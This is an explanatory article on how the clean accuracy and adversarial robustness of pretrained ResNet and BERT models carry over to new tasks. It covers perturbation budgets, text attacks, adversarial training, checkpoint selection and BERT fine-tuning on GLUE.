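# How the Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained ResNet and BERT Models Transfer to New Tasks

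## Pretrained models, new tasks and adversarial inputs

Transfer learning means training a neural network on a large general dataset, then adapting this pretrained model, or checkpoint, to a smaller, more specific "downstream" task. Two widely reused families are ResNet, an image network published by Microsoft researchers in 2015, and BERT, a text network published by Google researchers in 2018. People reuse them because accuracy tends to carry over to new tasks. For example, a network that can already classify photographs into a thousand categories usually needs far fewer labelled examples to learn ten new categories than a network trained from scratch.

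Accuracy in this ordinary sense is measured on unaltered inputs, while adversarial robustness is how well a model performs on inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail. A model can be highly accurate on unaltered inputs and still fail on altered ones, so evidence that accuracy transfers to a new task is not evidence that robustness does.

### The two networks

Before ResNet, adding layers to an image network beyond a certain depth made it worse. Overfitting was not the cause, since the error rose on the training images as well. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, pointed out why this is strange. A deeper network can always match a shallower one by copying its layers and letting the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training somehow failed to find that solution, so they built the pass-through into the architecture.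 A residual block takes an input x, computes F(x) with two or three convolutional layers (banks of small filters that slide across the image), and outputs

$$x + F(x)$$

If changing a block's input would not help, training only has to push the weights inside F towards zero. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of a plain network from 27.94% to 28.54%. With residual blocks, which added no parameters, the same change lowered the error from 27.88% to 25.03%.

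ImageNet classification is also the usual pretraining task for a ResNet. The training set has 1.28 million images, each with one of 1,000 labels. Near the end of the network, a pooling step averages the features over all positions in the image, and a single linear layer turns the resulting vector into 1,000 class scores. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, that vector has 2,048 entries. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* lists one such checkpoint as having 25.6 million parameters and describes it as both a classifier and a "feature backbone", meaning the network without its last layer.

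BERT works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It is an encoder, so it turns a text into one vector per token and does not generate new text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, made it bidirectional, so that each token's vector depends on the words on both sides of it. That rules out the usual training task for language models, predicting the next word, because the answer would already be in the input. Instead, the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network is trained to predict the original tokens from the surrounding text. The procedure replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It uses this mixture because the mask token never appears in downstream tasks, and a network that had learned to predict only at masks would do poorly on them.

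BERT was pretrained on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a corpus of books (800 million words). In a second pretraining task, it predicted whether one passage really followed another. RoBERTa, a successor, dropped this task and used roughly ten times more data, according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The original BERT has a base version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and a large version with 24 layers and 340 million parameters.

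ResNet and BERT are both far from the frontier of AI now, but they remain in ordinary use. ResNets are common in medical imaging. *Interpretable Tile-Based Classification of Paclitaxel Exposure* (2025) describes ResNet-50 as a widely used backbone for microscope images of tissue, though it also cites a comparison on breast-cancer images in which newer vision transformers scored higher. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) calls ResNet-50 a powerful backbone but warns about overfitting on small datasets.

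The 2026 review recommends encoders for text tasks with inputs of bounded length and outputs that are labels, spans of text or retrieval scores. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which trained matched pairs of encoders and text generators, found that encoders with up to a billion parameters are the best models in their size range for classification and retrieval, although models with seven billion or more top the public leaderboards. Developers still weigh the two approaches when choosing a production classifier, and *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller BERT that costs less to run) with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analyst firm theCUBE Research counted about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text encoder several years old. Automated systems account for many such downloads,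 so the figure reflects how much software depends on the model more than how many people chose it this year.

### Adapting a model: f(x) = W g(x)

Both networks share an outline. Everything before the last layer turns the input into a vector of features, and the last layer turns the features into scores, one per class. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, write this as

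$$f(x) = W g(x)$$

where g is the backbone and W is a matrix with one row for each class. The model's answer is the class with the highest score. For BERT, g(x) is usually the final vector of a special classification token that stands in front of every input.

To adapt the model to a new task, one replaces the output layer with a new W that has one row per class. W is much smaller than the rest of the model. A ten-class image task on ResNet-50 needs 10 × 2,048 = 20,480 new weights. A two-class text task on BERT-base needs 2 × 768 = 1,536, compared with the 110 million already in the model.

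Linear probing trains only the new W and leaves g as pretraining left it. Full fine-tuning trains W and g together, starting g from its pretrained weights. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) calls these procedures "fixed-feature" and "full-network" transfer. Intermediate approaches train only part of g. *CLAIRE-DSA* (2025), a system for checking the quality of X-ray images in stroke treatment, started from ImageNet ResNets, froze most of each network and fine-tuned only the last three residual blocks.

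Full fine-tuning is the standard choice for BERT. Probing is questionable because, as Devlin and colleagues note, the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, since pretraining trained it only to predict whether two passages belong together.

The formula also shows why anyone would expect robustness to carry over at all. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the input. The scores then move by

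$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = W\,[\,g(x+\delta) - g(x)\,]$$

If an adversarial perturbation barely changes the backbone's features, it also barely changes the scores, unless W has very large entries. Linear probing leaves the backbone unchanged. Full fine-tuning can change it, and the ordinary training loss does not reward keeping the features stable under perturbation.

### Adversarial examples in images

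An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the model gives a wrong answer. For images the limits are usually a bound on the change to any single pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

The images that satisfy this form the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") ball of radius ε around the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 4, which few people would notice.

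However, the attacker can change all the values at once, and a standard 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 of them. Suppose a class score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights of equal magnitude. Random changes of ±ε would mostly cancel out, so their typical total effect would grow with the square root of the number of values. If the attacker matched the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, nothing would cancel and the effect would grow in proportion to the number of values. For 150,528 values, the attacker's effect would be about 388 times the typical random effect. Real networks are not linear, but this simplified calculation suggests how changes too small to see can add up to a different answer.

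Researchers also use other norms. Salman and colleagues limit the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 norm), while many others limit the change to each pixel, and an ε in one norm cannot stand in for the same ε in another. With any of these norms, anyone can compute exactly whether a changed image is within the budget, but that does not make the budget a good model of human sight. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes no noticeable difference to a viewer, yet can put the image far outside the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the ℓ∞ ball central to its approach and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research.

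### Adversarial examples in text

A reader can see even the smallest edit to a text, which replaces, adds or removes a character. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which replacing "film" with "films" reverses the prediction of a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. Attacks on text are therefore usually required to preserve meaning, whether they swap words for synonyms or misspell them in ways a reader would easily correct.

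The number of edits to a text is easy to count exactly, but it doesn't measure how much the meaning has changed. Replacing one word turns "a summer's day" into "a winter's day" and changes the meaning, while a dozen mistyped characters can leave the meaning of a line intact. Morris and colleagues list four constraints that an attack may have to meet: the edited text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, shares enough characters with the original, and does not make a reader suspect tampering. Which of them apply depends on the attacker's situation. For example, someone distributing a pirated document hardly cares whether its readers notice the edits.

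In practice, attack programs judge whether an edit preserves meaning by computing a similarity score between word vectors or sentence vectors, and they accept any edit that scores above some threshold. Many edits that change the meaning pass this test. One attack on BERT changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the model's classification went from positive to negative. A human reader might well agree with the new classification, in which case the model made no error. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits from two leading attacks preserved meaning, the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70 on a five-point scale, below the 4 that they propose as a minimum. After they tightened one attack's thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

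Adversarial attacks can still change the meaning of the text they alter. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports an attack that did well on automatic scores, but human judges found that only 7% of a sample of its texts kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The attack drew its replacement words from a masked language model, which is trained to fill gaps in text, as BERT is in pretraining, and a word that fits a gap can easily be the opposite of the original.

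Another laboratory can reproduce the set of inputs covered by an image model's robustness figure from just the norm and the maximum perturbation size. For text models, that set depends on the constraints of the particular attack program, so two robustness figures are comparable only if those constraints match.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget; for text, researchers often call this accuracy under attack. The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the model to misclassify. If a model has 90% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy, the attack succeeds on 60 of every 90 such inputs, a rate of 67%.

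The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, which replaces the ordinary training objective with one that Mądry and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, (x, y) is an input with its correct label from the data distribution D, L is the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's answer is), and S is the set of changes within budget. For each training input, the inner step finds the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered input. The inner step is an attack on the current model, and repeating it throughout training takes a lot of computation.

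If the loss stayed low for every allowed change, no attack within the budget could succeed on those inputs. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by following the loss uphill in small steps from random starting points. They tried 100,000 starting points on each of five images and reached nearly the same loss every time for a given image. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that other methods of this kind would not find a much higher loss. The protection was partial, with their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, keeping 46% accuracy against their strongest attack.

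The same formula covers two procedures, which later sections treat separately. It describes robust pretraining when D is the large general dataset, before anyone knows the downstream task, and robust fine-tuning when D is the downstream data. For text, S is a list of permitted rewrites, and the search for the worst one has to choose among separate words, whereas an image attack can change pixel values continuously.

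### Noise, blur and new data sources

"Robust" is also used more loosely to describe a model that copes with grainy or blurred pictures, or with scans from a different hospital. *Pre-trained Under Noise* (2025) uses the word this way when it tests ResNet-50 and other pretrained networks on noisy images of bone fractures. Such noise is random, so the relevant quantity is the average loss over random changes. Adversarial robustness concerns the maximum loss, which can be much higher than the average, as the toy calculation above shows. A model that handles visible grain may still fail under a change of 4/255 chosen to make it fail.

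Adversarial robustness also only weakly implies robustness to ordinary changes in the input. A model that resists every change within a small ball around an image will resist random noise that stays inside the ball, but realistic blur or a new scanner usually moves the image well outside it. From here on, "robustness" alone means adversarial robustness.

### Three questions about transfer

The claim that a model "transfers well" can be divided into three claims. The figures below are invented and describe three copies of one architecture, all attacked with the same method and budget.

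| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Robust, ImageNet | Clean, new task | Robust, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | – | – | 72% | 0% |
| Standard backbone | 76% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Robust backbone | 64% | 40% | 92% | 12% |

The standard backbone reached 90% accuracy on the new task, while the model without pretraining reached 72%, so pretraining helped. Comparing the 90% with the 76% on ImageNet would not show whether accuracy transfers, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

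Here the robust backbone gives higher clean accuracy than the standard one, 92% against 90%, even though it was the worse ImageNet classifier. Salman and colleagues observed the same pattern on many real image tasks. Their finding applies only to unaltered inputs.

Whether robust accuracy survives adaptation depends on the comparison. At 12%, it is higher than the standard backbone's 0%, which could be reported as a transfer of robustness. Compared with ImageNet, however, most of the protection is lost. The attack overturned 38% of correct answers on ImageNet (24 of every 64) and overturns 87% on the new task (80 of every 92). The 92% accuracy in the neighbouring column does not show this loss.

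Nern and colleagues trained new output layers for several tasks on a network with robust ImageNet pretraining. The network reached 92% clean accuracy and 16% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 91% clean accuracy and 85% robust accuracy on a set of landscape and street photographs.

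## Choosing a ResNet for accuracy on a new image task

The main metric published with most ResNet checkpoints is their accuracy on ImageNet. It can be a very good or a nearly useless guide to clean accuracy on a new task. This depends largely on how the checkpoint was trained, whether the backbone will stay frozen, how many labelled images the new task has, and whether those images resemble photographs from the web.

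### How well ImageNet accuracy predicts

The main evidence for using ImageNet accuracy to choose a ResNet comes from Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They compared 16 convolutional networks, including ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, whose ImageNet accuracy ran from 71.6% to 80.8%. For a fair comparison, they retrained all 16 with the same settings instead of downloading published weights. They then adapted each network to 12 datasets with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. Some datasets contain everyday objects, scenes or textures, and others require finer distinctions, such as telling apart 196 models of car.

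On each dataset they tried linear probing, full fine-tuning, and training the same architecture from random weights. Because a gain of one percentage point means more at 99% than at 50%, they converted each accuracy p to log odds before averaging over the datasets:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, going from 50% to 60% counts the same as going from 90% to about 93%, since both multiply the odds of a correct answer by 1.5.

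ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with average downstream accuracy for linear probing (r = 0.99) and full fine-tuning (r = 0.96), but much less for networks trained from scratch (r = 0.55).

Training from scratch keeps the architecture but discards the pretrained weights, which helps separate their effects. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, the from-scratch correlation was 0.29, which could easily be chance. On these datasets, a better architecture alone gave no dependable advantage, and the benefit of a better ImageNet network came mostly from its weights. On the five larger datasets, the correlation was 0.86, so good architectures helped even without pretraining. For someone with a few thousand labelled images, the choice of pretrained weights should therefore matter more than the architecture alone.

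ImageNet accuracy correlates with average accuracy after fine-tuning on 12 datasets (r = 0.96), but the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy is not always more accurate on a particular dataset. ResNet-152 was more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet (79.3% vs. 76.9%). After fine-tuning, it was also more accurate on Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds (94.5% vs. 92.5%), but less accurate on Aircraft, which has 100 kinds of aeroplane (85.3% vs. 86.6%).

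When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the linear probes with publicly available weights, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and linear-probe accuracy fell to 0.37 and was no longer statistically significant. They traced the difference to four training choices common in the Inception family of networks: label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels), dropout (switching off random features during training), an extra classifier attached partway through the network, and a missing scale parameter in the normalisation layers. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but they changed linear-probe accuracy by about as much as the gap between the worst and best networks. Full fine-tuning removed most of the difference. For a frozen backbone, ImageNet accuracy can therefore rank checkpoints that share a training recipe, but it may mislead when the recipes differ.

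### Probing, fine-tuning or starting from scratch

The results for ResNet-50 alone show how much the method of adaptation matters. All accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Training images | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 75,750 | 74.1 | 87.8 | 84.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.8 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Cars | 8,144 | 59.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 58.5 | 86.6 | 79.6 |
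| Pets | 3,680 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 78.1 |
| Caltech-101 | 3,060 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 65.6 |

Probing does nearly as well as fine-tuning on Pets and slightly better on Caltech-101, a collection of common object types, but much worse on Cars. Most of the breeds in Pets are ImageNet classes. ImageNet also has more car images than the Cars training set, but it sorts them into only 10 broad types, so pretraining didn't require the network to distinguish one model year from another.

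Fine-tuning beat probing in 179 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, and beat training from scratch in 189. The margin over training from scratch was sometimes small. Inception v4, the best network on Cars, reached 93.3% with pretraining and 92.7% without. Pretraining still made training much faster. Fine-tuning needed an average of 26 passes through the data to come close to its best result, while training from scratch needed 444.

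With very little data, on subsets of 47 to 800 images in total, probing matched or beat fine-tuning. The advantage of pretraining can fade quickly as the training set grows, and on Aircraft it disappeared by 1,600 images.

### Adversarially trained ResNets

Adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy, so on the evidence above it should produce worse backbones. Salman and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and versions of ResNet-50 two and four times as wide. They trained each model on ImageNet both normally and adversarially, with ℓ2 budgets from ε = 0.01 to ε = 5. Adversarial training at ε = 3 lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8%.

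They then adapted the networks to 12 image tasks, 11 of them from the earlier study. With a frozen backbone, the best robust network scored 95.50% on CIFAR-10 and the best standard one scored 81.29%. On Aircraft, the scores were 44.24% and 38.52%. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, where the scores were 98.70% and 97.72%. On Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets, the two kinds of network then scored within 0.2 points of each other.

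For each architecture, the best robust network was chosen from up to nine ε budgets and compared with a single standard network. Even if all these networks were equally good, the highest robust score would still look better by chance. Salman and colleagues ruled out lucky adaptation runs as the explanation by choosing ε with one set of random seeds and measuring accuracy with another.

However, the headline figures sometimes compare different architectures. On Aircraft with frozen backbones, the best standard network is a ResNet-18, while the best robust one is a ResNet-50 four times the usual width. When both networks were ordinary ResNet-50s, adversarial training still raised accuracy from 37.3% to 41.8% on Aircraft and from 79.6% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10.

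The standard baseline used by Salman and colleagues is also rather weak. Kornblith and colleagues got 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 58.5% on Aircraft from the frozen features of a standard ResNet-50, and the Aircraft result is well above anything the robust networks achieved. They trained their own checkpoint, fitted the classifier to whole images and tried 45 regularisation strengths, whereas Salman and colleagues used random crops and tried two learning rates. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters most, but a carefully tuned classifier might well shrink the advantage of robust features.

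Widening ResNet-50 improved CIFAR-10 accuracy more consistently for the robust network than for the standard one. With the networks frozen, going from normal to double to quadruple width took the standard network from 79.6% to 81.3% and back to 79.8%, while the network trained at ε = 3 rose from 94.8% to 95.1% to 95.5%. Training the widest network at ε = 0.01, a budget so small that ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, raised its CIFAR-10 probe accuracy from 79.8% to 89.9%. The same budget added only 2.5 points at normal width. Robustness is unlikely to explain all of that 10.1-point jump, and some of the apparent benefit of width may have another cause.

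### Choosing ε

The best budget varied a lot between tasks. It was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, while most other datasets did best with values about ten times smaller. Salman and colleagues suspected that the best budget depends on how fine the details separating the classes are. Suppose a single pixel determines an image's class, and its value differs by δ between two classes. A network trained to ignore changes up to ε will miss the distinction whenever δ is smaller than ε, even though a standard network could learn it perfectly.

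CIFAR images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and the researchers enlarged them to the size that an ImageNet network expects. Each original pixel then covers many new ones, so the differences between classes become large. To test the idea, they shrank the images in the other datasets to 32 × 32 and enlarged them again. These are some of the results for a frozen ResNet-50, in per cent:

| Dataset | Standard | ε = 0.5 | ε = 3 |
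|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, original images | 90.9 | 89.6 | 82.5 |
| Pets, shrunk and enlarged | 54.0 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| Cars, original images | 44.5 | 47.3 | 40.3 |
| Cars, shrunk and enlarged | 13.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 |
| Food-101, original images | 65.5 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| Food-101, shrunk and enlarged | 36.5 | 44.9 | 46.5 |

A large ε lowers accuracy on sharp photographs but raises it on blurry ones, as it does on CIFAR. This fits the explanation well, although Salman and colleagues treat resolution as a crude stand-in for fine detail and do not consider the matter settled. A wrong choice can lower accuracy considerably even with full fine-tuning. On Pets, ResNet-50 reached 88.1% at ε = 5, compared with 93.5% for the standard version.

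Robust networks can transfer better despite lower ImageNet accuracy, so ImageNet accuracy is not a reliable guide to transfer accuracy when a shortlist mixes levels of robustness. It can be when robustness is held fixed. The researchers trained six other architectures at ε = 3 and fine-tuned them fully on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy explained almost all the variation in their CIFAR-10 accuracy, with an R² (the square of r) of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for standard versions of the same six. At ε = 3, however, R² was only 0.72 on Pets and 0.38 on Flowers, both below the values for standard networks. With only six networks, one failure can distort the result, and one of them scored only 27% on Flowers.

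All these figures are clean accuracies, since the study did not attack the adapted models.

### Object detection with and without pretraining

A classifier only has to identify what is in an image, but a detector must also draw a box around each object, and ImageNet labels contain no information about position. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether detectors need ImageNet at all. They trained the same detector, built on ResNet-50, from pretrained and from random weights on COCO, a standard detection dataset with 118,000 training images. They measured average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds the right objects and places their boxes accurately.

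On a typical fine-tuning schedule, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 AP and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After three times as many training steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. The longer schedule is still a fair comparison because pretraining itself involves about a hundred passes through more than a million images, so the detector trained from scratch saw fewer images in total.

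Shrinking the training set eventually brought the advantage back:

| COCO training images | Pretrained (AP) | From scratch (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

The threshold of between 3,500 and 10,000 images is specific to COCO. PASCAL VOC, an older detection dataset, has about 15,000 training images, yet the pretrained model still scored 82.7 on it, compared with 77.6 for the model trained from scratch. He et al. suspect that the number of labelled objects matters as well as the number of images, since a VOC image contains 2.3 objects on average and a COCO image about seven.

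Training length can also decide such comparisons in classification. Goldblum, Souri and colleagues (2023), in *Battle of the Backbones*, report that ResNet-50 reached 55.3% on Aircraft with pretraining and 20.7% without, far below the 86.6% and 79.6% in the first table above. They trained for 100 passes over about 3,000 images in batches of 1,024, or roughly 300 weight updates, while Kornblith and colleagues made 20,000 updates. The 35-point gap in *Battle of the Backbones* may be partly due to stopping the network without pretraining far too early.

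### Images that do not come from the web

Like ImageNet, all 12 datasets in the Kornblith study came from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned 19 networks, with extensive tuning, on each of six datasets collected for practical purposes. The correlations below cover the networks with over 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The slope is the gain on the new task, in points on a 100-point scale, for each extra point on ImageNet.

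| Task | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

These correlations are for single datasets, so they are bound to be noisier than an average over 12. Noise can't fully explain the difference, though, because the same team reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10 with its own set-up. The range of networks doesn't explain it either, since every network in the earlier study also scored above 70%. The team also ruled out the number of classes, the size of the datasets and the size of the networks. The remaining explanation is the source of the images, which differ more from ImageNet than the web datasets do on a standard statistical measure.

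Most networks scored above 99% on the satellite task, leaving almost no room for improvement. On the eye-disease task, stronger image augmentation, larger input images and extra training data raised the score by at least 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. With those changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and ResNet-152 scored 0.890, so the extra hundred layers did not improve the score.

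Fang and colleagues also found that, on four of the six tasks, a network's average accuracy on the other five predicted the ranking of the candidates more reliably than its ImageNet score did. A result from a related practical task therefore deserves more weight than an ImageNet score.

Pretraining may add little on medical images. Goldblum and colleagues found that ResNet-50 scored 86.8 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, with ImageNet pretraining and 86.7 from scratch. On satellite images it scored 98.3% with pretraining and 89.6% without, so pretraining can still help on unusual kinds of images. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared ImageNet weights on X-rays with weights from DINOv3, a method that learns from huge numbers of unlabelled web images. For ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network, the choice of weights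 changed scores by at most 1.2 points, while enlarging the input from 224 to 512 pixels improved the ImageNet version by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

### ResNet-50 against newer backbones

ResNet-50 is no longer the most accurate choice at its size. Goldblum and colleagues compared backbones with fewer than 30 million parameters and ranked ConvNeXt-Tiny first across their tasks, followed by SwinV2-Tiny, a transformer that processes an image in local windows. After full fine-tuning, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 89.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.7% for ResNet-50, and 49.9 AP on COCO, compared with 46.6. ResNet-50 did better on satellite images, scoring 98.3% to ConvNeXt-Tiny's 95.7%.

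Some of the larger gaps come from the short training described above. For example, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 96.0% on Flowers and ResNet-50 scored 86.5%, but ResNet-50 had reached 97.5% on that dataset in the Kornblith study. Among very small networks, EfficientNet-B0 was best for classification and ResNet-18 was best for detection.

Changing the pretrained weights can help as much as changing the architecture. A ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3 that also needs no labels, reached 74.1% on Aircraft, compared with 55.3% for the version pretrained on ImageNet labels and 70.0% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower than the labelled version's, at 79.1% compared with 80.4%.

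Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, used ResNet-50 as the conventional baseline for finding defects in steel, rubber rings and metal castings, and aircraft in aerial photographs. ConvNeXt-Tiny did better than ResNet-50 once fully fine-tuned. DINOv3 weights gave ConvNeXt-Tiny the best results on colour images after full fine-tuning but had no clear advantage when frozen. On X-rays of castings, ordinary ImageNet weights gave the best results whether frozen or fully fine-tuned.

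### A selection procedure

1. Look for published results on a task with similar images, and give them more weight than ImageNet accuracy. Use ImageNet accuracy to rank checkpoints only when the new images resemble web photographs and the checkpoints share a training recipe and a level of robustness.
2. Shortlist three or four checkpoints. A standard ResNet-50 and one pretrained without labels are sensible starting points, with ConvNeXt-Tiny added if nothing requires a ResNet. Add adversarially trained ResNets if the backbone will stay frozen or the images are small or blurry, trying ε near 1 to 3 for such images and about a tenth of that for sharp ones.
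3. Adapt every candidate by the method intended for the final model, with the same search over learning rates and regularisation. With fewer than about a thousand labelled images, try linear probing as well as full fine-tuning. With 10,000 or more, include a network trained from scratch if the budget allows a long run.
4. Choose on validation images, then repeat the winner and the runner-up with new random seeds. If they are within a point or so of each other, take the cheaper one and spend the remaining effort on input resolution, augmentation and more labels.
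5. Measure clean accuracy once on test images that played no part in the choice. If resistance to attack matters, test it separately before making the final selection, because the ranking may change.

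## Choosing and fine-tuning BERT for accuracy on a new language task

Practitioners usually fine-tune all of BERT's weights, whereas with a ResNet they have to decide whether to freeze the backbone. The main difficulty with BERT is random variation between runs. Two runs with the same data and settings can produce models whose accuracy differs by many points, or models that are equally accurate but have learned different rules.

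### BERT on the GLUE tasks

The usual measure of BERT's accuracy on new tasks is GLUE, a collection of English tasks on single sentences or sentence pairs. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT for each of eight GLUE tasks and compared the results with OpenAI's first GPT, which had the highest previous average score.

| Task | What the model predicts | Training examples | GPT | BERT-base | BERT-large |
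|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether a sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 392,000 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 363,000 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 108,000 | 87.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| SST-2 | Whether a line from a film review is positive | 67,000 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | 45.4 | 52.1 | 60.5 |
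| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 5,700 | 80.0 | 85.8 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 3,500 | 82.3 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| RTE | Whether a sentence implies another | 2,500 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | | | 75.1 | 79.6 | 82.1 |

Most of these scores are accuracies, but QQP and MRPC use F1, which penalizes both missed matches and false ones. STS-B uses a rank correlation, and CoLA uses a correlation on which random guessing scores 0. BERT-large's biggest gains over GPT came on two of the smaller tasks, CoLA (15.1 points) and RTE (14.1 points).

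BERT-base has almost the same size and architecture as GPT, except that each token in GPT can draw only on the words to its left. But BERT also had about four times as much pretraining text, so the 4.5-point gap between their average scores doesn't isolate the effect of reading in both directions. To control for this, Devlin and colleagues pretrained more copies of BERT-base on the same text with parts of the method removed. Removing the task of predicting whether one passage follows another lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 84.9% on QNLI, but by half a point or less on MNLI, MRPC and SST-2. When they also restricted the model to left-hand context, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.5% on MRPC and from 83.9% to 82.1% on MNLI, so reading in both directions does matter. The passage task is less clearly useful, since later developers found that it slowed pretraining without improving results.

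Larger BERT models were more accurate, even on tasks with small datasets. Going from 3 layers to 24 raised accuracy from 79.8% to 87.8% on MRPC and from 77.9% to 86.6% on MNLI. These figures are averages over five fine-tuning runs, but individual runs on small datasets are much less dependable with BERT-large than with BERT-base.

### Fine-tuning step by step

Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, and a training example consists of "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", with the label "not implied". The program joins the two sentences into one input, with a separator token after each. The new output layer W turns the classification token's final vector h into class scores s, and the loss is

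$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad s = W h$$

where y is the correct class. W starts with small random values, so the two classes begin with roughly equal probabilities and the loss is near ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose that partway through training the scores are 1 for "implied" and 0 for "not implied". The model then gives the wrong answer a probability of 73% and the right one 27%, and the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The gradient lowers the first score and raises the second, and it passes back through W into all 12 layers, so every weight in the network changes a little.

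Devlin and colleagues recommend batches of 16 or 32 examples, two to four passes through the data (epochs), and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵, all lower than the 10⁻⁴ used in pretraining. Fine-tuning is quick enough to try every combination of these values. Starting from the pretrained model, every result in their paper took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, a Google accelerator. They found that tasks with over 100,000 labelled examples were far less sensitive to these settings than small ones.

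The number of weight updates varies widely between tasks. Three epochs of MNLI take 36,750 updates with batches of 32. RTE has about 2,500 training examples, so three epochs take only about 470 updates with batches of 16. The learning rate usually rises from zero over the first tenth of the updates, then falls back to zero, so warm-up on RTE lasts fewer than 50 updates.

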